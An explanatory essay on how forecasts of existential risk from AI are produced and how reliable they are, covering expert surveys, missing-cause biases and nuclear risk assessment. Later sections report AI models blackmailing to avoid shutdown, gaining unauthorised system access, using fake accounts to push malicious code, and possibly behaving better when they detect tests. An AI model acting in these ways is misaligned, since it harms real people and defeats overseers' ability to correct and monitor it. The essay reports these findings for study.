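# What forecasts of existential risk from AI leave out, and how far they can be trusted

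## What a forecast of existential risk from AI consists of

Existential risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Researchers, philosophers and forecasters have tried for years to estimate this probability, which the AI industry has nicknamed p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Individual estimates range from below one in a million to near certainty. Such estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI developer Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) described the online panic that followed. A week later, Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support such figures.

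A forecast is a stated probability that a defined event happens by a given date. People easily lose track of both the event and the date. Hubinger's forecast covered a decade, but Shendruk restated it as "by 2030", which shortens the period to about four years. Events vary even more, so two people can give very different probabilities without disagreeing. The philosopher Toby Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe, which includes futures in which people survive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that could describe many different outcomes.

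A scenario is a detailed account of one way events could go, with or without a probability attached. A model is the set of factors, and the links between them, from which a forecaster derives a number. It may be written as equations or exist only in the forecaster's head. Either way, it leaves some things out. For example, if a forecaster imagines AI systems improving every year while the law stays as it is today, the model omits how governments would react.

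Forecasters sometimes leave a factor out on purpose and say so. The result is a conditional forecast, a probability that holds only if a stated assumption is true. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged the years 2025 to 2030 under "business as usual", meaning that governments and organisations add no new AI-specific protections. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, with the threshold set far below extinction, at a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. A conditional forecast like this is reasonable as long as nobody reads it as a prediction of what will happen once governments react.

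An all-things-considered forecast is the number a forecaster ends up with after adjusting a model's output for what the model leaves out. The forecaster first weights the estimate for each condition by how likely that condition is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June of that year, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A forecaster who accepts both numbers, thinks rapid progress 30% likely and treats everything else as slow would get 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. The forecaster then has to judge, without a formula, how far to move the 4.4% up or down to account for what a model with only two speeds of progress leaves out.

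Conditional forecasts still have a practical advantage. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that an official given only an estimate of 20% learns little about whether a particular policy would change that probability.

### Three ways of making the number

One way is to multiply. The forecaster splits the road to catastrophe into steps and gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

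P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A forecaster might estimate a 50% chance that very powerful AI arrives by 2070, a 20% chance that such systems then seek power against their makers' wishes, and a 30% chance that they then succeed permanently. Multiplying these gives 3%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used a longer chain of this kind to reach his estimate of about 5% by 2070. This method makes each assumption explicit, so a critic can dispute one factor without disputing the others. But errors compound. If each of the three factors should be half as large again, the result rises from 3% to 10%. The product also covers only catastrophes that pass through every step, so any other route is counted as zero until someone adds it.

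Another way to forecast the risk is to ask people for their judgement, in surveys or in tournaments with prizes. The people asked are usually experts in AI or superforecasters, people with a measured record of high accuracy on short-range questions. A judgement can take in anything the person has thought of, which makes it harder to say what has been left out. Hadshar's summary of one large tournament, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the arguments that teams of forecasters wrote down. Some teams argued that safety research would keep growing, that regulation would work and that humans would defend themselves, but the final percentage does not show how much weight each of these arguments got. An expert's single figure also does not show how uncertain that expert was. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on questions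 about AI progress in general, about half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from uncertainty within each expert.

The remaining method is to simulate or narrate a path to the event. In a simulation, the forecaster writes down how quantities such as computing power and research speed affect one another, runs the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from plausible ranges, and counts how often the event occurs. A narrative, such as the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, follows one course of events in detail. Narratives are good at showing how one development could lead to another, but they are a poor source of probabilities because every added detail makes that exact story less likely. Sarma and colleagues, whose numerical forecasts concern the arrival of human-level AI rather than extinction, recommend using even numerical forecasts the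 way defence planners use scenarios. Those planners prepare for a plausible and serious contingency without first agreeing on its odds.

None of these methods makes up for a shortage of evidence, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They contrast AI with asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate how large one would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters of AI risk have no such record of past cases and no physical theory to calculate from. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the tournament rationales and found mostly the kind of speculation about superintelligent machines that anyone might offer.

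### How far apart the estimates are

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and related fields. Over four stages, they made forecasts and then revised their numbers and written reasons in teams. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the answers of the other experts and superforecasters, and those who predicted best scored highest. The organisers also awarded prizes for good written arguments.

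For extinction caused by AI, which the organisers defined as a fall in the human population below 5,000, the median answers were these:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The medians for 2100 differ by a factor of eight, and the AI experts differed even more among themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially moved the other. The institute later picked 22 people because they disagreed, and the gap between them was wider still. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe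 by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Different views about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of this disagreement. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement is about what happens after such AI exists.

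*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records don't clearly favour either group.

A forecast depends on who takes part and how the question is worded. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. The institute also asked members of the public about human extinction from any cause, using two wordings. The median answer was 5% when people were asked for a percentage, and 1 in 30 million when they were asked for odds and given some very unlikely events as examples. An institute employee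 guessed that wording would sway experts and superforecasters less, which seems right, but the public's answers differed by a factor of more than a million, so a much smaller effect could still be large.

Estimates still differed widely in 2026. In February, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The respondents had chosen to work on the problem, the question did not name AI as the cause, and they interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction itself below 10% and added that permanent disempowerment need not make the future bad.

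The institute's survey of May and June 2026 allows a cleaner comparison, because its definition of catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, matches a question from the 2022 tournament. The median AI expert in the tournament gave that event a 12% chance by 2100. The median expert in 2026 gave it 10%, even assuming rapid progress. The two panels drew on different people, so this is weak evidence that experts changed their minds, but it doesn't suggest that four years of fast progress had generally raised their estimates.

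### A die with hidden faces

A forecaster can be unsure in three ways, and the same percentage can represent any of them. For example, a person might want to know the chance of rolling a six with a die on a table.

If you can see every face of a die and exactly one is a six, the probability of rolling a six is one in six. The remaining uncertainty is due to chance, so studying the die for longer will not reduce it.

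Now suppose two of the die's faces are hidden. The four visible faces show no six, and the person thinks the hidden ones are equally likely to include no sixes, one or two. The true chance of rolling a six is then zero, one in six or one in three, and the average is again one in six. This is parameter uncertainty. The person knows what to count but not its value, and could learn it by looking at the hidden faces.

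Structural uncertainty is not knowing whether the model contains the right factors and links. If somebody might swap the die before the roll, the rule "count the sixes and divide by six" doesn't account for a swap, so a person who relies on it will still answer one in six, however carefully they count the faces. In a forecast about AI, the probability that training produces a system with harmful goals is a parameter, while whether to include governments that shut such systems down is a question of structure.

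None of this changes the answer for a single roll, but it does for ten. The chance of at least one six in ten rolls is 84% if the whole die is visible and 61% if two faces are hidden, because the die may have no six. A possible swap also matters more over ten rolls, since there are ten chances for it to happen, and the new die could have more sixes than the old one or none.

### The argument for discounting the forecasts

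One common case against taking the forecasts at face value runs as follows:

1. The models are incomplete.
2. The gaps matter more as the horizon lengthens.
3. The gaps mostly exaggerate the risk.
4. So readers should discount the forecasts.

Hardly anyone disputes that the models are incomplete. The claim about long horizons is plausible, for the reason the ten rolls illustrate, but the tournament figures are a reason not to state it too simply. The gap between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts grew in percentage points for later dates but shrank as a ratio, from a factor of 200 for 2030 to a factor of eight for 2100.

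The critics' argument depends mostly on the claim that the gaps exaggerate the risk, and critics often move to it from the much easier claim that the forecasts are unreliable. An unreliable number could be far off, but calling it too high requires knowing the direction of the error. If a bathroom scale can be ten kilos out either way, subtracting five kilos from every reading will not improve it.

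When an estimated probability is small, allowing for error can raise it. If a forecaster estimates 3% but thinks 0.3% and 30% are just as likely to be right, the average of the three figures is about 11%.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that forecasts of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They argue separately that the forecasts are probably inflated, partly because people already worried about AI are more likely to join the communities that produce them. This selection effect would apply even if the models were complete. A critic who wants to lower the estimate because of what the models omit has to show that the missing processes would mostly have reduced the risk. Without that evidence, the omissions justify a wider range around the estimate, in both directions.

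## Why forecasters leave important factors out

Forecasters leave things out for several reasons, and whether more work would help usually depends on the reason. A forecaster who skipped a step for lack of time can add it later, but one who never thought of the step doesn't know it is missing.

### Gaps that forecasters know about

Forecasters often know that a factor matters but have no data to estimate it. One example is the chance that a government would switch off a dangerous AI system that much of its economy depended on. No government has faced that choice, so there are no past cases to estimate from.

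Even a long record of past events may not include any as extreme as the one being forecast. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The death tolls follow a regular curve, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack wipes out humanity in the next 50 years. But the data span only a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the curve would have to hold across a further ten-millionfold range. If it bent slightly downward, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, and those deaths involved today's systems, not the ones people fear. Experiments can fill some of these gaps. For example, developers can test how often a monitoring program catches a misbehaving model, but not how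 often it would catch a model more capable than any they have built.

Other factors are too complicated to model, even when there is evidence about each part. In the competition between AI developers, for example, each company sets its pace partly by guessing how fast the others are moving, while all of them react to investors and regulators. A forecaster may simplify by treating connected events as independent, which can go badly wrong. As titotal recounts, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance in 2015 of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had assumed a 50% chance of surviving each stage of the contest and multiplied the chances together. But a candidate strong enough to get through the early stages was also more likely to get through the later ones, so 50% was probably too low for those. More effort does help here, because a forecaster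 can include the connections between events, but somebody then has to estimate how strong each connection is.

A narrative leaves things out because it has to follow one path. A writer describing how an AI system escapes its developer's control, for example, has to decide whether the engineers notice an early warning sign. If they notice, the story may end there, so the writer has a reason to make them miss it. Writing more stories helps, which is one reason *AI 2027* has two endings. But covering every combination of ten decision points with two outcomes each would take 1,024 stories.

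Many forecasters also assume that people will keep behaving as they do today. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, reviewed the methods behind estimates of many kinds of catastrophe. Unless an estimate stated otherwise, they took it to assume that people would stay about as committed to reducing the risk as they were at the time. For AI, this could mean assuming that developers in 2060 will spend the same share of their budgets on safety as they do now. A forecaster can replace that assumption with a trend or a range, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because people may react to the forecast itself. Rowe and Beard point out that if forecasters overestimate a danger, people may work harder to prevent it, making it less likely.

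People's reactions can also make things worse. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) give the example of dams and levees in *Facts vs. Fears*, a paper on how people judge risk. Dams and levees make floods rarer, so people feel safe and build on the flood plain, and the average yearly loss in dollars ends up larger than before. So a forecaster who adds human reactions to an AI forecast can't assume that they will all lower the risk.

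Forecasters who make conditional forecasts leave factors out deliberately, for example by assuming that no government slows AI down. These omissions are the easiest to correct, since the forecaster already knows what to add.

### Causes that nobody listed

The hardest gap to fix is a factor the forecaster never thought of. We can recognize such factors only in hindsight. In 2010, for example, hardly any forecaster would have considered that AI systems might be safer because they write out their reasoning in plain English, where developers can read it.

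In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people allow for causes missing from a list. They used a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes, for a car that would not start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) plus a seventh called "all other problems". The researchers asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by starting failure and to estimate how many delays each branch caused.

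Some students saw a tree with three branches removed. The instructions warned them that the remaining categories probably did not cover everything. If the students had fully accounted for the missing branches, they would have moved all of those branches' probability into "all other problems". The table shows the answers of the students and of professional car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

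| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students who saw the first pruned tree moved only about a sixth of the missing probability into "other". They gave most of the rest to the branches they could still see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two-fifths of what they should have, though this estimate is based on only 13 mechanics who saw the full tree and 16 who saw the pruned one. The amounts people should have moved were calculated from other participants'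 answers, not from records of real breakdowns, so they show that people's answers were inconsistent but not which answer was closest to the truth.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three of the explanations psychologists have proposed for why people give too little weight to causes that a diagram leaves out. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may be unsure where a cause belongs and assign it to a branch that is still in the diagram. Or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. A reader of an AI forecast could make any of these mistakes, and the last is especially tempting when the list of factors comes from well-known experts.

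In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. This matters for the claim that gaps in AI forecasts mostly exaggerate the risk, because a forecaster who misses some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe will probably estimate the risk too low. The estimate will be too high if the forecaster instead misses ways of preventing one.

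It helps to ask more people to add to the list of factors, especially people from different fields, but nobody can tell when the list is complete. Forecasters can reserve some probability, called a catch-all, for everything they have not listed, but they have no list of those factors to base its size on.

### How detail changes a judgement

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), the paper that reported the car experiment, the three psychologists also found that people judged a branch more important when they saw it as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later built a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to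 a person's mind. The judged probability of A, when B is the alternative, is:

P(A) = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Suppose that for some reader "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "AI causes no catastrophe" has a support of 9. The reader's judged probability of catastrophe is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. Someone then spells out the catastrophe as "an engineered plague, a war between automated armies, a seizure of power by machines, or something else". Each item brings its own reasons to mind. If these raise the catastrophe's support to 2, its judged probability rises to 2 ÷ 11, or about 18%, although the reader has learned nothing new. Spelling out the safe outcome in the same way (researchers fix the problem, governments step in, companies hold back, or something else) might double its support to 18, which would bring the judged probability of catastrophe back to 2 ÷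 20, or 10%.

Each step added to a story makes it less likely, but a vivid story about one route to catastrophe can still make catastrophe in general easier to imagine. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more probable, whatever the evidence shows. They cite the 1970s debate over recombinant DNA, in which scientists raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms might escape from laboratories. The scarier the speculation became, the more publicity it got, and the field's leaders soon regretted mentioning the possibility.

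Detailed rescue stories should have the opposite effect from detailed disaster stories. A reader might lower their estimate of the risk after reading how a small accident frightens two governments into joint inspections, and the inspectors find a faulty model in time. But that story is not evidence that inspections will work, just as a story about a rogue machine is not evidence that one will appear. A forecaster who has read far more detailed disaster stories than rescue stories should worry that the imbalance has skewed their estimate.

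Tversky and Koehler found that spelling out possibilities matters less when people estimate frequencies than when they estimate probabilities. But the students in the car experiment were estimating frequencies and still went badly wrong. Human extinction is also hard to turn into a question about how many cases out of a hundred.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers in the 1970s had much better information than AI forecasters have now, but they still struggled with causes missing from their risk estimates. In 1972 an adviser at the US Atomic Energy Commission met Norman Rasmussen, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology professor the commission had recruited to estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major nuclear power plant accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says the adviser was persuaded by the plan but troubled by it.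 A reactor had thousands of safety components, and nobody had attempted such a calculation before.

Rasmussen's team started from events that could begin an accident, such as a broken pipe, and followed what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They used fault trees to calculate how often a system would fail, based on the failure rates of its parts. They then multiplied the probabilities along each path and added the results for paths that ended in the same kind of accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

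Multiplying the chances of separate failures gives the right answer only if the failures are independent or the analysts allow for the links between them. Suppose a reactor has five backup cooling systems and each has a 1-in-100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 10 billion. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fire that disables all five, the chance of losing them all is about 1 in 1,000, which is ten million times higher. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the plant's builders had not kept the control cables apart.

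In 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the method but concluded that it was "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when drawing such trees. In practice, the analysts had to show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. The reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people were negligible, as Rasmussen's team had treated them.

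The reviewers also found omissions that made the risk look too high. The study left out people's ability to adapt during an accident because the team could not quantify it. Lewis and colleagues called this a major source of overestimation and gave the example of the Browns Ferry fire, where the operators improvised and kept the reactor under control. The same fire also illustrated an omission that made the risk look too low.

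Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its error ranges were too narrow. This fits other research on expert judgement. According to Slovic and colleagues, when people give ranges that they are 98% sure contain the right answer, the answer falls outside them 20% to 50% of the time. The reactor team had used the same kind of procedure to set its ranges.

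The power industry's research institute claimed to know more about the direction of the error. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* said that the study's probabilities were at most four times too low and were most likely quite pessimistic. The industry had an obvious interest in that answer, but it did give a limit on how far the study could have understated the risk. People who say that AI forecasts exaggerate the risk rarely offer a comparable limit.

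In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open, coolant leaked out and the operators misread the situation. The study had identified small leaks and human errors as important contributors to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving both too little attention. The accident suggests that an incomplete model can still identify the right dangers, though one accident isn't enough to tell whether the study's overall probability was right.

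The NRC now treats completeness as a separate kind of uncertainty. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs*, revised in 2017 and still current in August 2026, covers probabilistic risk assessments, the type of calculation that Rasmussen pioneered. Besides parameter uncertainty, it describes two forms of structural uncertainty: not knowing which of several models is right, and not knowing which risks the model leaves out. For example, disagreement over how a pump seal fails is uncertainty about which model is right, while a calculation that omits earthquakes is incomplete.

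When analysts know their model leaves out a risk, the NRC allows them to add it or to use a bounding analysis, in which they show that the risk would be too small to matter even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Neither method works for risks that nobody has recognised. For those, the NRC relies on safety margins, such as building equipment to withstand more than the analysts expect it to face.

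### Applying the same methods to AI

Researchers have started to adapt these methods to AI. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, surveyed the early attempts and found them far from comprehensive. Most published scenarios cover a single type of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and few follow the whole chain of events from the source of danger to the harm. Most attempts to estimate risk only measure what a model can do, which is just one input to the estimate. A model's score on a test of biological knowledge does not show how many people would try to misuse it or what would stop them.

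Touzet and colleagues also found that researchers tend to overlook links between events. An AI developer could easily repeat the cable problem at Browns Ferry by using copies of one model to test a new system, monitor it and review the code it writes. A blind spot in that model would then weaken all three checks at once.

Some of these gaps exist because the field is young, and more work should close them, but others will be harder to close. Rasmussen's team had engineering drawings and failure records for pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable blueprint, because training adjusts billions of internal values until the system performs well, and nobody designs the individual parts. That makes it difficult to list the ways a system could fail and to build in a margin against failures missing from the list. Touzet and colleagues want developers to combine estimated risks with firm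 guarantees, as the nuclear industry does, but they accept that current AI systems are too opaque for strong guarantees. A bounding analysis would be difficult too. For government intervention, for example, a forecaster would have to allow for everything from no effect to the complete prevention of a catastrophe.

### Why omissions matter more over long periods

It may be reasonable to assume that laws, companies and safety methods will stay roughly the same over one year. Over 75 years that assumption is almost certainly false, and even a slow change that the model omits can affect the result more than anything the model includes.

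Suppose a forecaster assumes that the risk of an AI catastrophe will stay at 1% a year. The table compares this assumption with two others, in which the yearly risk starts at 1% but halves or doubles every 25 years.

| Yearly risk | Total risk over 5 years | Total risk over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 25 years | 4.6% | 27% |
| Stays at 1% | 4.9% | 53% |
| Doubles every 25 years | 5.2% | 92% |

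The choice of row barely affects a five-year forecast, but over 75 years it matters more than almost anything else in the model. Using the wrong row causes an error of less than 3% of the risk in any one year, but the error compounds. The arithmetic is no reason to prefer the row with the lower total.

Sarma and colleagues report that in surveys of AI researchers, the median date by which respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. The date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. Each shift was about a third of the time that had remained in 2022. These forecasts are about AI progress rather than catastrophe, but the shifts suggest that forecasts of more distant events are off by more years.

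How far ahead a forecast looks matters less if most of the danger falls in a short period after very powerful AI arrives. A forecaster then needs to know what laws and safety methods will exist when it arrives, and whether people can react quickly enough afterwards. Today's laws and methods may be a fair guide if it arrives in 2028, but probably not if it arrives in 2070. However, very fast AI progress could bring decades' worth of change in a few years, and then even a forecast for 2030 would have the problems of a long-range one.

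## Gradual progress in making AI safe

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Most safety work makes incremental progress, which means it makes a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. For example, a new training method might halve how often a model deceives its users. Some forecasts instead treat alignment as a problem that researchers either solve in time or don't. Nobody has a complete solution, which would keep an AI system safe however capable it became. But airlines never found a complete solution to crashes either, and flying still became far safer.

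### What a single probability hides

Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe often use one fixed number for the chance that alignment fails. Carlsmith's chain, which Hadshar sets out, includes a 40% chance that it is much harder to build powerful systems that don't seek power than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI researcher Nate Soares gave nearly the same step a 95% chance and estimated 77% for the whole chain, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

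Neither figure changes with the date, although the chance of failure surely depends on how much safety work people do first. Soares evidently agreed, since he wrote that most of the chance of survival in his estimate came from having more time than he expected. He also told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if human-level AI arrived after 2070.

Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment has a 60% chance of failing if powerful AI arrives in 2030, 40% if it arrives in 2045 and 20% if it arrives in 2060. If the three dates seem equally likely, the average is 40%. But if the forecaster writes down only the average and AI arrives in 2030, they will still be using 40% when their own estimate for that date was 60%.

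### Adding up yearly risks

One way to include progress is to estimate the risk separately for each year and then combine the years:

P(catastrophe within n years) = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

Here r₁ is the chance of a catastrophe in the first year, r₂ is the chance in the second year if none has happened yet, and so on. Each bracket is the chance of getting through one year safely. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance of getting through every year safely, and subtracting that from 1 gives the cumulative risk.

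A constant risk of 1% a year gives the 53% over 75 years mentioned earlier, since the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all 75 years is 0.99^75, or 47%. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 5% of its value each year, to 0.95% and then 0.90%, it ends near 0.02%, and the total risk over the 75 years is 18%. If it rises by 5% of its value each year instead, it reaches 37% in the last year, and the total is over 99%.

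The table repeats the calculation for other starting figures.

| Yearly risk over 75 years | Starts at 0.5% | Starts at 1% | Starts at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5% a year | 9% | 18% | 33% |
| Stays the same | 31% | 53% | 78% |
| Rises by 5% a year | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

An annual risk that starts at 2% and falls by 5% a year gives about the same total as one that stays at 0.5%. So leaving out the fall distorts the result about as much as making the starting figure four times too high.

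The trend also affects the risk over the very long run. Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes a catastrophe almost certain eventually. But a risk that starts at 1% and falls by 5% a year adds up to about 18%, even over thousands of years, and about three-quarters of that comes in the first 25 years.

A forecaster who thinks the falling and rising trends are equally likely should average 18% and nearly 100%. The result is about 59%, slightly more than the 53% for a constant risk. To get below 53%, the forecaster would have to think the falling trend is at least 57% likely.

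Risk may not fall even if safety work makes steady progress, because more capable systems can do more damage. If growing capability adds 10% to the risk each year and safety work removes 5%, the risk rises by 4.5% a year (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). Safety work would have to remove about 9% a year to keep the risk constant.

### The argument that safety work will keep pace

According to Hadshar, the teams in the 2022 tournament who expected safety research to keep growing were also hopeful because AI systems might help with it. Others wrote that safety was progressing more slowly than AI, that people might get only a few attempts at making AI safe, and that developers might invest too little because each would prefer the others to bear the cost.

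The optimistic argument relies on four steps: dangerous problems appear while AI systems are still too weak to do enormous harm; researchers can measure those problems; fixes that work on today's systems also work on stronger ones; and developers apply them. Safety work removes a problem only if it passes all four steps. If nine out of ten problems pass each step, developers will fix about two-thirds of them, and the remaining risk will depend largely on how dangerous the other third are.

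### Whether problems appear early

In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from across the industry, including its own Claude models, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional test scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) points out that models were not yet capable enough for such a tendency to be catastrophic, so Anthropic had time to work on it.

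Early problems help developers make AI safer only if someone notices them. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real computer system during a hacking test. Its testers had told it that it was in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly connected the test to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company did not find the incident until August. An earlier search through roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. Developers now release new models every few months, so a seven-month delay matters more than it would if AI took decades to become dangerous.

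Other problems may not appear in weak systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly as they grow. Soares expects such jumps, arguing that an AI system that gets 90% of the way to designing a working molecular machine does not get 90% of the machine's effect. Carlsmith replied that most technologies improve gradually even when they look all-or-nothing. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years before one could cross the Atlantic.

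Most of the history of technology supports Carlsmith's view, but he conceded that a model ten times larger might be much better at reasoning than its predecessor. If it were, the problems a developer faces could go from harmless to dangerous in a single training run.

### Whether researchers can measure the problems

Researchers already have tests for many kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and helping with disguised harmful requests. They also use automated audits, in which one AI system puts another through long simulated conversations and looks for bad behaviour. Developers can use the results to see whether a fix works.

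The most important problems may be harder to score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research includes many tasks with no clear standard for a right answer. If AI systems do this work, they may make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, even without attempting sabotage. The developer would then be confident in an unsafe system. This is worse than a known failure, which the developer could respond to by holding the system back.

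A model may also behave better when it detects a test. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

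Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the test. If they recognised it, the improvement in their scores overstates how much better they would behave elsewhere.

Measurement is also getting harder in one respect, because developers can learn less from models' written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on ways to inspect the calculations inside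 a model directly, which could make up for some of the loss.

### Whether fixes carry over to stronger systems

A fix can carry over to situations that researchers did not train the model for, or to more capable models. The best evidence from 2026 is mostly about new situations.

Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to reduce misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4. In three fictional tests, where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI system turning down similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the system's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with roughly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

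The researchers then trained the model on examples quite different from the tests, in which a human user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI system gave advice. The model did just as well on the tests with one twenty-eighth as much data, and it did better on a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AI systems behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These results support the idea that a model can learn something more general than how to pass one test.

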